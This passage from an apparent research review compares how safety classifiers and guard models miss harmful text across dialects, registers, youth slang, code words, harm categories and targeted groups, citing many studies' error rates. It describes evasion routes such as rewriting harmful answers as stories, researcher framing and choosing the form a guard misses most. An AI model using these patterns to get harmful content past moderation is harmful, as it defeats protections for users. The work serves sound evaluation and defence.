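The researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that Sabadin founded and runs, Harding co-founded and Kingston advises. The paper argues that classifiers should judge what a message does instead of the words it contains, an approach the company works on. This commercial interest bears more on that argument than on the error rates. The researchers tested no Tuteliq product, ran models that anyone can download, and released the output for every text.

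Treating Arabic as a single language hides further differences. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) compares safety classification in Modern Standard Arabic and regional dialects, with the meaning kept the same where possible. It reports substantial gaps between dialects, particularly for the Maghrebi varieties of North Africa. Its texts come from a controlled setting, so they may lack the mixing of languages common in real posts.

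### Singlish and Singapore's other languages

Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, draws words and grammar from Malay, Tamil and Chinese languages such as Hokkien. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RabakBench, a test set built from 1,341 Singlish texts. Some came from local web forums, either unaltered or rewritten as instructions to a chatbot. Language models generated about a fifth of the 1,341 texts to fool moderation systems. Three language models labelled the texts by majority vote. GPT-4o mini then translated the whole set into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and each translation kept the label of its original.

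Chua and colleagues ran 13 moderation systems on all four versions and reported the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that are really harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

The table gives the scores for seven of the systems, in per cent.

| System | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
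| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |

F1 is an awkward measure here because 76.6% of the texts are harmful. A system that flagged everything would have a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 76.6%, for an F1 of about 87%. None of the 13 systems averaged an F1 that high across the four languages. A high score in the table may therefore come partly from a tendency to flag harmless text.

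AWS Bedrock Guardrails scored an F1 of 0.6% in Tamil. About 1,027 of the 1,341 texts were harmful, so a score that low means the system caught a handful of them at most and missed more than 99%. By the same arithmetic, it missed between 35% and 50% of the harmful texts in Singlish. Most likely, its makers never prepared the version tested to handle Tamil, but an operator who uses it in a country where Tamil is an official language would still have almost no protection against harmful Tamil texts.

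Of the four varieties, WildGuard did best in Singlish and Qwen3Guard did worst in it, although Qwen3Guard's four scores are within about five points of each other. Llama Guard 4 did best in Tamil, where several other systems failed almost completely.

Chua and colleagues contrast these scores with the higher ones developers had reported on English tests. WildGuard, for example, fell from 86.1% on English tests to an average of 47.3% on RabakBench. Most of that drop comes from Malay and Tamil, since WildGuard scored 78.9% in Singlish. The dialect could explain the gap of about seven points between English and Singlish, but the two sets of texts also differ in subject, difficulty and the proportion that is harmful. RabakBench has no standard English version, so it can't isolate the effect of writing in Singlish.

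The generated texts in the test set were those that had fooled at least one of five systems. Four of these five (OpenAI's and Amazon's services, Azure AI Content Safety and Llama Guard 3) are among the 13 that the researchers later compared. This affects the rankings, because some texts were selected for having fooled one of these four, but none for having fooled any of the other nine. The printed uncertainty ranges are also implausibly narrow. The range for Amazon's score in Singlish is less than a tenth of a point either way, when sampling 1,341 texts would normally leave an uncertainty of two or three points.

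The systems also mistook harmless text for harmful text. Singlish speakers commonly express frustration with an exaggerated phrase about jumping onto a train track. The human annotators recognised it as a figure of speech, but most of the systems flagged it as a serious sign of self-harm.

### Language models as judges of dialect

An operator who uses a general language model as the classifier needs it to give a statement the same verdict in any dialect. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, tested this with statements that people had already rated for toxicity from 1 to 5. They used translation software and rule-based programs to produce versions in 60 varieties from ten language groups. For one variety, a Bengali speaker from Dhaka paraphrased the sentences aloud, and speech-recognition software transcribed them. Three fairly small models then rated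 every version.

The researchers sorted the ratings into three bands and counted a model as correct if it chose the same band as the human raters. Their measure of dialectal consistency is

1 − average of |accuracy on the standard variety − accuracy on the dialect|.

Aya-23 scored 98.5% for consistency, Phi-3 Mini 98.4% and NeMo 91.8%. A model that is equally wrong everywhere would also score highly on this measure. On average, the three models agreed with the human raters only 49% of the time.

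A model's consistency across dialects is useful only alongside its accuracy, as results for Finnish show. Aya-23's accuracy was 45.6% in standard Finnish and between 42.9% and 45.6% in 23 dialects, which gave it a consistency score of 99.0%. NeMo's accuracy was 53.7% in standard Finnish and between 36.9% and 43.9% in the dialects, which gave it a score of 87.5%. NeMo was clearly less reliable on dialect, but much of its lower consistency score comes from being better at standard Finnish. Aya-23 was wrong more than half the time in every variety, despite its near-perfect consistency score.

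In English, the differences were modest. Aya-23 and NeMo each lost 4.1 points of accuracy when a program rewrote the statements in African American English. Accuracy counts overrating and underrating toxicity as the same error, so the results don't show whether the models rated those statements as more toxic or less. The dialect would help an evader if it lowered the ratings but hinder one if it raised them, as it did with NSFW-T.

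Faisal and colleagues asked three models for verdicts in a fixed format that software can read. All three complied more than 92% of the time in English, but less often in most other languages. In Bengali, NeMo's rate of usable answers was 46.5 points below that of the best model. The researchers warn that this may have inflated NeMo's Bengali scores, which cover only the texts for which it gave a usable answer. If a live service lets through texts with no readable verdict, every formatting failure on a harmful text becomes a miss that the published accuracy does not count.

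*Who Speaks Matters* (2025) did not change the whole dialect of the texts it used to test hate-speech classification. It added either a phrase stating the speaker's linguistic identity or features of the corresponding dialect. Across four models and five identities, the dialect features changed the verdict more often than the explicit statement did. Counting changed verdicts has the same limitation as measuring accuracy, because the count includes changes in both directions.

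Larger models changed their verdicts less often in that study, which suggests that dialect within a language may become a smaller problem as operators adopt stronger models. Differences between languages seem harder to reduce. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested five models on five tasks in 25 languages. The models' verdicts on the same material in different languages had an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Using a larger model or training on more languages did not directly improve this agreement. The results for the larger Qwen3Guard are consistent with this, since it improved in nine languages but missed more hate in the two where it was already weakest.

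## Register and style

Few people can write convincingly in a dialect that isn't their own, but almost everyone uses several registers, such as those of formal letters, text messages and bedtime stories. Someone trying to exploit a classifier's weakness in one of these registers therefore doesn't need translation software.

### What counts as a change of register

Register depends on the occasion and dialect depends on the writer, so a feature that appears in both someone's messages to friends and their letters to an employer is more likely to be part of their dialect than of a register. Recipes and contracts differ in topic as well as register, so comparing a classifier's error rates on them can't isolate the effect of register.

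Disguised spelling alters the letters of a word so that software no longer recognises it. Unlike casual writing, it would have little purpose without a filter. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes users of the gaming platform who disguised spellings and tried new variants of messages that the filter had blocked. This is deliberate evasion on a real service, but, like the spammers' misspellings, it involves no change of register. A few persistent users sent most of the harmful messages. The researchers probably undercounted these messages, because the best model they used to pre-select messages missed 27.6% of the harmful ones.

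Youth slang is hard to classify as either a register or a dialect. It is like a register in that a teenager can leave it out of a school essay. But it also belongs to an age group, much as a dialect belongs to a region, and an adult who tries to use it may get it wrong. Slang also adds new words, so it is difficult to tell whether a model reacts to the informal style or to the vocabulary. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) avoids this problem by using English, Hebrew and Russian words that have both a slang and a literal sense, so the same word appears in the informal and the standard sentences.

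Coded vocabulary replaces the usual words for a subject and can appear in any register. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai and found 13 types of code word. These were stable terms that the community understood. A code word may start as a way to avoid a filter and become ordinary vocabulary once community members also use it among themselves where there is no filter.

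Register and topic are hard to separate in professional jargon, because a chemist's vocabulary reveals both. A fair test of register would compare a technical text with a plain-language version of the same chemistry. Jargon can also make formal writing look different from what people expect. The Bengali prompts in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) used more English in the official style than in casual chat, with median shares of Latin letters of 18.1% and 7.9%. Anyone who treated mixed language as a sign of informality would have sorted these prompts wrongly.

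Fiction is the hardest case because it can change what the writer is doing as well as the register. Retelling facts as a story changes only the register, but when one character in a novel threatens another, the writer is not threatening a real person.

### Four safety judges and three styles

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest paired test of style. It tested four safety judges, classifiers that decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful: ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and the judge from HarmBench, a set of tests for chatbot safety. The test used 100 answers, half of them harmful according to a majority of three people.

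Eiras and colleagues used a language model to rewrite every answer as a list, a news report and a story. They then had the new versions labelled by hand, with the original labels hidden. The new labels matched the originals perfectly for lists and stories, and agreement was 0.99 for news reports.

The table converts the paper's rates into counts. Each cell shows how many of 50 harmful answers were missed, then how many of 50 harmless answers were flagged.

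| Judge | Original | List | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 / 11 | 7 / 8 | 12 / 10 | 18 / 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 / 5 | 24 / 5 | 26 / 4 | 35 / 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 / 6 | 1 / 6 | 2 / 8 | 1 / 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 / 6 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 6 / 3 |

For answers in story form, the miss rate rose from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench judge, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. It did not rise for Llama Guard 3, which instead flagged three more harmless answers.

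WildGuard's miss rate rose sixfold, but that is only five more misses. If style made no difference and exactly five verdicts changed, all five would change in the same direction about 6% of the time, so chance remains a plausible explanation. The HarmBench judge's increase of twelve misses is harder to attribute to chance. A paired test would give a p-value of about 2% even if the misses on the originals and on the stories overlapped as little as possible. ShieldGemma's increase of ten misses could be anywhere from weak to very strong evidence, depending on how many verdicts also changed in the other direction.

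The HarmBench judge's rise of 24 percentage points is also the largest of twelve comparisons, so it is probably an overestimate.

The three judges that missed more harmful stories also flagged fewer harmless ones. The small toxicity classifier did the opposite with African American English, flagging more of both harmful and harmless text. A lower threshold for stories might catch some of the harmful ones the judges missed, but the operator would first need a reliable way to identify stories.

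These results, like those for the machine-written dialects, are much weaker evidence about stories that people write themselves. Length may also contribute to the results, since the one story printed in the paper is more than twice as long as the original text beside it.

The result also matters for chatbot research, which uses judges like these to count successful attacks. Judges are already unreliable on answers that chatbots give under attack. If they also miss harm in stories, a chatbot that answers in story form will look safer than it is.

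Unusual styles can also cause guard models to flag harmless answers. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model reword chatbot answers and counted how often at least one new version changed a guard model's verdict. Ordinary paraphrases changed the verdict for fewer than 1% of the answers that a guard had confidently rated safe. Rewording in a set of styles that included legal and Shakespearean English changed it for 6.5% of such answers with the larger Llama Guard 3 and 18.9% with the larger Granite Guardian, a guard model from IBM.

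Pinneri and Louizos found many more changes among answers that a guard had confidently rated unsafe. When these answers were rewritten in unusual styles, at least one version passed Llama Guard 3 in 58% of cases and Granite Guardian in 20%. These percentages start from the guard's own verdict, which may have been wrong, so they are not miss rates. The percentages for ordinary paraphrases include 50.00, 60.00 and 75.00, which suggests that the guards confidently rated very few answers unsafe. The study compared the same content in different forms, but a small language model, rather than a person, checked that the meaning had stayed the same.

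### Formal and colloquial text

Bengali is well suited to a test of formality because its newspapers and its text messages differ in grammar and vocabulary as well as tone. Islam and colleagues built 879 prompts about harms such as fraud, trafficking and drug dealing in Bangladesh. A native speaker wrote 309 of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 generated the other 570, each of which native speakers reviewed. The prompts present each harmful act in several forms, including formal newspaper Bengali and colloquial Bengali mixed with English. Two annotators independently labelled the register of 143 prompts and agreed on 94% of them.

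The researchers ran two guard models on the prompts and collected answers from 18 chat models. The table gives the guards' miss rates and, in the last row, the share of the chat models' answers that were partly or fully harmful.

| | Formal | Colloquial |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, prompts missed | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, prompts missed | 9.9% | 17.5% |
| Chat models, harmful answers | 63.3% | 45.8% |

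Both guards did worse on colloquial prompts, while the chat models did worse on formal ones. Llama Guard 4 missed about 6 of the 174 formal prompts and about 21 of the 190 colloquial ones. If it screened the prompts, and the chat models answered the ones it missed in the same way as the rest, about 2% of formal prompts and 5% of colloquial prompts would lead to a harmful answer. Colloquial Bengali would then be the weaker point of the combined system, but an operator who tested only the chat models would conclude that formal Bengali needed the most attention.

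The test's prompts differed in framing as well as formality. The formal ones read like newspaper investigations, while the colloquial ones read like requests to a friend for help. This framing could matter more than the grammar. In English, presenting the writer as a researcher raised Llama Guard 4's miss rate from 7.5% to 48.5%, an increase of 41 points, compared with the 8-point gap between formal and colloquial Bengali.

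The prompts also include no harmless controls. A guard that flagged nearly everything in formal Bengali would have a low miss rate there even if it couldn't tell a harmful request from a journalist's ordinary question. *Say It Differently* (2025), a study of style in chatbot prompts, also lacks harmless controls. It reports that restyling harmful requests increased harmful answers across all the models and test sets it covered.

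Models sometimes handle casual writing better than formal writing. *LoraxBench* (2025), which tests general language skills in 20 Indonesian languages, found that every model did better in casual than in formal Javanese. The paper suggests that casual Javanese is more common in the available text. Sundanese and Madurese showed no consistent pattern. These tasks do not involve detecting harm, but the results give operators a reason to measure accuracy in each language separately instead of assuming that classifiers are least accurate on slang.

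### Whether the harm survives a change of style

A classifier may be correct to pass a harmful text after a change of style, because the new version may no longer be harmful. Instructions turned into a story can lose their quantities, and an abstract summary may be too vague to follow.

Researchers usually answer this objection by having people label the new versions. Eiras and colleagues did this, and no label changed for the stories, so the objection fails for that test if harm is treated as a yes-or-no question. The printed example supports their result. The original answer names two general methods of attack, and the story keeps both while adding atmosphere. A reader would learn about as much from either version, although the original had little detail.

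Relabelling can also confirm the objection, as it did for 16 of the 100 paraphrased comments that Achara and Chhabra read.

But a yes-or-no label can stay the same while the text becomes less useful to someone planning harm. The Bengali study shows the difference because it graded answers by whether they gave only general information about a harmful method or included specifics such as prices, doses or scripts.

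| Request | Partly or fully harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Direct English | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| Formal Bengali | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Colloquial Bengali | 45.8% | 7.7% |

The models gave harmful answers more often in formal Bengali than in English, but gave fully harmful answers less often. According to Islam and colleagues, the models often responded to formal requests with mock newspaper articles that described a crime in general terms. Formal Bengali requests produced more harmful answers than colloquial ones, whether one counts all harmful answers or only the fully harmful ones.

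Finer grades are harder to assign reliably. When two native speakers labelled the same 300 answers, their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is complete agreement) was 0.59 for safe versus unsafe but only 0.29 for the four grades. A non-specialist can recognise that a story concerns a dangerous process but may not notice that a necessary step is missing. For technical harms, convincingly answering the objection that the meaning changed would require specialists to judge what each version still enables a reader to do.

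### Youth slang

*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested 100 expressions used by people born since 2010. Four language models, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and 24 young people aged 11 to 14 had to explain each expression and identify any risk in it. The young people recognised the risk 92% of the time, the moderators 38% and the parents 35%. The models scored from 32.5% (Llama 3) to 42.3% (Claude).

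The models correctly identified the basic meaning of the expressions more often, 58% to 68% of the time, so part of their difficulty was detecting when a familiar phrase could hurt someone. Many of the phrases can be praise or mockery, depending on the conversation. Professional moderators did no better than the best models, which suggests that sending uncertain messages to human reviewers would help little unless the reviewers knew the slang.

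These scores can't be converted into miss rates, because the test measured explanations of expressions, while a classifier has to flag messages, usually with some conversation around them. The study also didn't compare the expressions with plain-English versions of the same content, so it can't show what a writer would gain by using slang. Young people helped define the correct answers, which probably raised their own score.

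Readers of different ages can label the same remark differently. In *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with 66 Chinese participants aged 13 to 21 and collected 5,092 remarks that adults considered harmless but young people might not. The participants were less likely to call a remark toxic if it came from a friend than from a stranger. A classifier that passes one of the collected remarks is correct by the adults' standards but wrong by those of some young readers. Li and colleagues varied the reader, not the register, so their results concern whose judgement the policy should follow.

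### Coded and in-group vocabulary

A keyword list can't catch a new code word until someone adds it. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, tested whether language models could work out such words from context. They took 80 posts about opioids and 80 about other subjects, all containing words that can be opioid slang, and replaced those words with the names of Pokémon characters, leaving the rest of each post unchanged.

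The four models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, missed an average of 41.3% of the 80 altered opioid posts, or about 33. They wrongly flagged only about one of the 80 other posts. Two keyword lists found fewer of the opioid posts than the models did. Working out how many of the models' misses were due to the invented words requires knowing how many of the original posts they also missed. GPT-4 made no mistakes on 100 example posts with real slang, but the researchers had used those posts to choose its instructions, so the perfect score overstates its accuracy.

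The task was to find posts about opioids, whether or not they were harmful. A post describing a relative's overdose should count as a hit in this study but should pass a content classifier. The result therefore shows that context often reveals what a new word means, but it doesn't measure how often a harmful message would get past a classifier.

A keyword list that includes known slang also flags the ordinary uses of those words. "Smack" can mean heroin or a blow, and among 5,895 tweets containing the word, the best keyword strategy had an F1 score of only 0.9%. If that strategy flagged every tweet, the score implies that roughly one in 220 was about opioids. The language models handled the ambiguity better, scoring between 54% and 86%, but models differ in how they balance missed cases against false alarms. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested several on coded language in Chinese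 customer reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but also raised more false alarms, while Qwen2.5 7B was the most precise. The test did not compare coded reviews with plain versions of the same reviews, and coded complaints about food are not harmful content.

Even identifying an extremist group's code words takes expertise. *IYKYK* (2025) describes experts who look at a word and examples of its use before deciding whether it belongs to the group's language.

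In-group language can also lead a classifier to flag people it should protect. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, who ran a widely used toxicity classifier on tweets by prominent American drag queens. Many of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The two groups tweeted about different things, so this was not a paired test, but it shows that toxicity scores can be badly misleading when friends use insults affectionately.

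Members of the group may disagree among themselves about the correct labels. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities label 100 posts for each of three slurs that some members have reclaimed. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A classifier's measured error rate on these posts would depend heavily on whose labels the researchers used.

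## Harm categories and targeted groups

A writer can drop slang or formality and still say the same thing, but the subject of a message is harder to give up. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon gains nothing from a classifier that misses most fraud. If that writer's goal fixes the harm category c, and m(f, c) is the miss rate for form f in that category, the best the writer can do is

max of m(f, c) over all forms f.

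High miss rates in other categories don't help this writer, but some writers have more freedom. For example, a swindler who only wants money can switch from one kind of fraud to another.

The writer can also reframe a request while asking for the same thing. In the Bengali study, Llama Guard 4 missed far more English prompts when they presented the writer as a researcher. An operator who compared only harm categories would not have found this weakness, because the requests stayed in the same categories.

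A classifier's accuracy can also vary with the group that a hateful text attacks. People who post hate about women rarely want to post it about Muslims instead, so a high miss rate for one group seldom gives anyone a reason to switch targets. It mainly leaves that group's members less protected.

### Miss rates by harm category

Guard models divide harm into different categories, so even comparing miss rates for fraud and weapons is difficult. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reproduces the policies of two guards for text and images. Llama Guard 3 Vision puts financial, drug, weapons and cyber crimes in one category and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in another. LLaVA Guard combines weapons with illegal drugs. A miss rate for "weapons" would therefore cover different texts under each policy.

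*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) mainly reports F1 scores for whole test sets, which can't be converted into a miss rate for any one category. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. The average score uses whichever mode did better on each test set. An operator has to choose one mode in advance, so they should expect a somewhat lower score.

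*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a study of Arabic chatbots, provides independent figures by category. Two people labelled 1,440 of the chatbots' answers, 120 in each of 12 categories, and a third settled disagreements. The table covers five of the categories, with false-positive rates calculated from the paper's accuracy and detection rates.

| Category | Harmful answers | Qwen3Guard, missed | Qwen3Guard, false positives | Llama Guard 4, missed |
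|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Non-violent crimes, including fraud | 58 | 8.6% | 11.3% | 81.0% |
| Sex-related crimes | 33 | 0.0% | 31.0% | 87.9% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 33 | 12.1% | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| Chemical, nuclear and similar weapons | 63 | 12.7% | 8.8% | 66.7% |

Small samples could explain most of the differences between Qwen3Guard's miss rates. It missed 5 of 58 harmful answers about non-violent crimes and 8 of 63 about weapons, a difference too small to show that it detects fraud more easily. A chi-squared test across all five categories gives a p-value of about 0.16. For Llama Guard 4, the p-value is about 0.03, so some of its differences are probably real.

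Qwen3Guard missed nothing in the sex-related crimes category, but it also flagged 31% of the harmless answers there, compared with 9% in the weapons category. This is much as if it applied a lower threshold to sexual subjects. Llama Guard 4 had its highest miss rate in the same category, which suggests that the guards' misses don't simply reflect some categories being harder than others.

All of these miss rates are probably too low. Abdelnasser and colleagues chose the answers so that about half had been flagged by at least one guard, a much larger share than in the full data. The sample therefore contains relatively few of the harmful answers that every guard missed.

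The wording of a classifier's policy can affect detection rates more than the difficulty of the category does. Khan and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 flagged 6.1% of their English requests for false articles, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6%. They attribute the increase mainly to a new defamation category in Llama Guard 3's policy, although other parts of the model had changed too. Llama Guard 2's policy hardly covered false claims, so its low rate doesn't show that they are very hard to detect.

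An auditor needs a classifier's scores to tell whether a category is difficult or just has a badly placed threshold. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test set unrelated to the similarly named guard model, measures detection and false-positive rates instead of how well classifiers rank content, because services such as Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrails don't return usable scores. Outsiders can measure a gap between categories in those services but can't easily tell whether a different threshold would close it.

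### The same sentence about seven groups

Hateful texts about different groups usually differ in wording, so a gap in accuracy between groups may only mean that the texts about some groups were harder to classify. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoided this problem by using 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published set of English tests for hate-speech classifiers. Each template has seven versions, identical except for the group named: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. Of the templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not.

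Four language models classified the sentences. Each had a balanced accuracy between 0.953 and 0.966 across all of HateCheck, high enough that most researchers would accept the model as a measuring tool.

Wang and Song compare the groups by their excess error. Let e(t, g) be 1 if the model misclassifies template t when it names group g, and 0 if it classifies it correctly. The excess error of group g is

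Δ(g) = average over all t of [ e(t, g) − (sum of e(t, h) over the other six groups h) / 6 ].

An invented template, "I can't bear to be near [group]", shows how the calculation works. If a model misses only the version about women, the template contributes 1 − 0/6 = 1 for women and 0 − 1/6 = −0.17 for each other group. If it also misses the version about immigrants, women and immigrants each get 1 − 1/6 = 0.83, and the other five groups each get 0 − 2/6 = −0.33. If it misses all seven versions, every group gets 0, because the sentence was equally hard to catch whichever group it named. A group's excess miss rate is its average value across the hateful templates. The seven groups' values always add up to zero, so an excess of zero means only that a group is as well protected as the others are on average, and protection may be poor for all seven.

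The table gives the excess miss rates in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Women | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |

Hy4 missed between 9% and 10% of the hateful statements about women and about 1% of the same statements about other groups. This gap hardly affects its overall accuracy because women are only one of the seven groups. If Hy4 missed statements about women as rarely as those about other groups, its average miss rate on these templates would fall by 1.2 points and its balanced accuracy would rise by only 0.6 points.

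The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat every template as independent. Some templates are respelled versions of others, and Hy4 tended to get both versions right or both wrong (a correlation of 0.55). Nine of its 32 misses on women were respelled sentences.

#### The reasons the models gave

The models also had to give a short reason for each verdict. Hy4 missed the version about women in 30 templates where it caught versions about other groups. In 22 of these, it described the statement about women as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, but cited protected status for at least one other group. DeepSeek did the same in 9 of 16 such templates and GLM in 4 of 6. Wang and Song identified these reasons by searching for set phrases. They treat the reasons as a model's stated criteria, which may not be what produced its verdict.

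Some of these sentences may mean different things when the group changes. A threat against "that woman" may have nothing to do with her sex, since "woman" is an ordinary way to identify someone. "That trans person" mentions a trait the speaker had no need to mention, which suggests the trait matters. But this difference in meaning can't explain why Hy4 also missed sentences that condemned women in general.

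#### Adding a definition

Wang and Song then repeated the test with HateCheck's own definition of hate speech in the instructions. The definition lists sex among the protected characteristics, so a model that had merely overlooked women should have improved. Hy4's excess miss rate for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither fall was statistically significant. The definition did not close the gap, but Wang and Song's conclusion that it leaves the gap intact is a little too strong, because the intervals allow for a reduction of about four points in each model.

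The definition also made Hy4 worse at detecting hate against immigrants. It lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and the model's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 statements it had caught before, and its stated reason was that the definition didn't list immigrants. Operators who add a list of protected groups to a language model's instructions should therefore check whether the model gets worse at detecting hate against groups they left out.

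Other apparent errors were disagreements about what counts as hate speech. All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences, whereas independent errors would have produced about three such cases. In 24 of the 26, the models flagged personal abuse or attacks on unprotected targets, which HateCheck's policy does not count as hate speech.

#### False positives and other evidence

GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. The excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points when the groups were compared on identical templates. Eight of the 13 false positives about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Much of the gap therefore came from the choice of test sentences, whereas the extra misses for women appeared even when the sentences were the same.

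*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), which repeated an earlier test of hate-speech detectors on text written by language models, also found an excess of false positives in texts about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so only 15% of these flags were right. The original study found no such pattern, so the new texts or their labels may be partly responsible.

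All four models in the template study come from Chinese companies, and the sentences are short and artificial. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They found that the targeted group affected hate-speech detection more than the political persona they assigned to the model. This is some evidence that the target matters in other models too, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the group's name the way identical templates do.

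Khan and colleagues used the same design with countries. They inserted the names of countries, and details such as their cities and politicians, into 440 English templates and asked Llama 3.3 70B to write the false articles. It did so for 83.3% of the requests about Eswatini and 65.6% of those about the United States. Chance accounts for part of any gap between the highest and lowest rates among 195 countries, but the rates also fell as countries' scores on the UN's Human Development Index rose. Because the study measured a chatbot's refusals, it shows which countries are less protected from generated lies but doesn't show what a classifier would miss.

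### Separating the language from the prompt

Some kinds of harm might be harder to recognise in particular languages. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure this with item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. The chatbots are the students, and the harmful prompts are the questions. For prompt i, chatbot j and language L, the probability of a safe answer is

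P(safe) = σ( α(i) × [ θ(j) + δ(j, L) − β(i) − γ(L) − τ(i, L) ] ),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The other terms are:

- θ, the chatbot's general safety, and δ, how much this changes in language L;
- β, the prompt's difficulty in English;
- γ, the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt;
- τ, the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language;
- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer chatbots from less safe ones.

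In English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

In an invented example, α = 2, θ − β = 1 and δ = 0. The chatbot answers safely in English with probability σ(2) = 88%. In a language with γ = 0.2, the probability for a typical prompt falls only to σ(1.6) = 83%, but for a prompt with τ = 1.5 it falls to σ(−1.4) = 20%. An average over all prompts in the language would barely reflect this failure.

The data alone can't determine whether extra difficulty belongs to γ or τ. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that seemed about equally difficult in every language as reference points, and kept most values of τ near zero unless the data strongly suggested otherwise.

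To see how much each part of the model matters, they predicted held-out results. Predictions from the language alone had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. The model without τ reached 0.89 and the full model 0.94. Most of the predictable variation therefore came from which chatbot received which prompt, and the pairing of prompt and language added a useful amount. Language alone predicted poorly partly because some chatbots were safer outside English and others were less safe.

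Language and harm category together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ, so knowing that a prompt is about weapons barely helps an operator predict whether a chatbot will handle it worse in translation. Zhang and colleagues call the other 91.8% specific to the prompt, but some of it is estimation error. The 8.2% is also a poor measure of the total effect of language, because γ already accounts for each language's average difficulty.

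#### The category table

Zhang and colleagues also took the 100 prompt-language pairs with the highest τ and sorted them by harm category. A prompt can belong to several of the 17 categories, eight of which are in the table.

| Harm category | Pairs | Mean τ |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 18 | 4.02 |
| Child abuse | 2 | 3.90 |
| Fraud and deception | 10 | 2.78 |
| Weapons | 16 | 2.70 |
| Violence and incitement | 23 | 2.44 |
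| Terrorism and organised crime | 1 | 2.28 |
| Self-harm | 3 | 1.93 |
| Sexual exploitation and trafficking | 2 | 1.87 |

The researchers conclude that physical harms such as theft and weapons transfer less well between languages than abstract ones such as discrimination. But one prompt about stealing a car supplies at least seven of the 18 theft pairs, with τ values from 5.0 to 8.6. Without those seven, the mean τ for theft falls to 2.1, below the 2.29 for hate speech. Native speakers also found that the Bengali version of this prompt asked about warming the car up, so a chatbot that answers it isn't failing in the way τ is meant to measure.

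Child abuse ranks second, but its mean is based on only two pairs. One of them is a question about selling drugs, and the Bengali version mistakenly refers to medicine instead. Fraud and weapons have more pairs and almost the same mean. The table can therefore help researchers find prompts that need checking, but it is weak evidence about which kinds of harm are easiest to get past a safeguard.

Chatbots that refused more prompts in one harm category tended to refuse more in the others, although the evidence for this was weaker on a second set of prompts. A separate classifier's accuracy could vary much more across harms if it was trained on many examples of one and few of another.

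### Combined subgroups

An audit can show acceptable miss rates for each register and each harm category but still hide a serious weakness in one combination of the two. For example, an operator might test a classifier on 1,000 harmful texts.

| Missed | Fraud | Weapons | Both categories |
|---|---|---|---|
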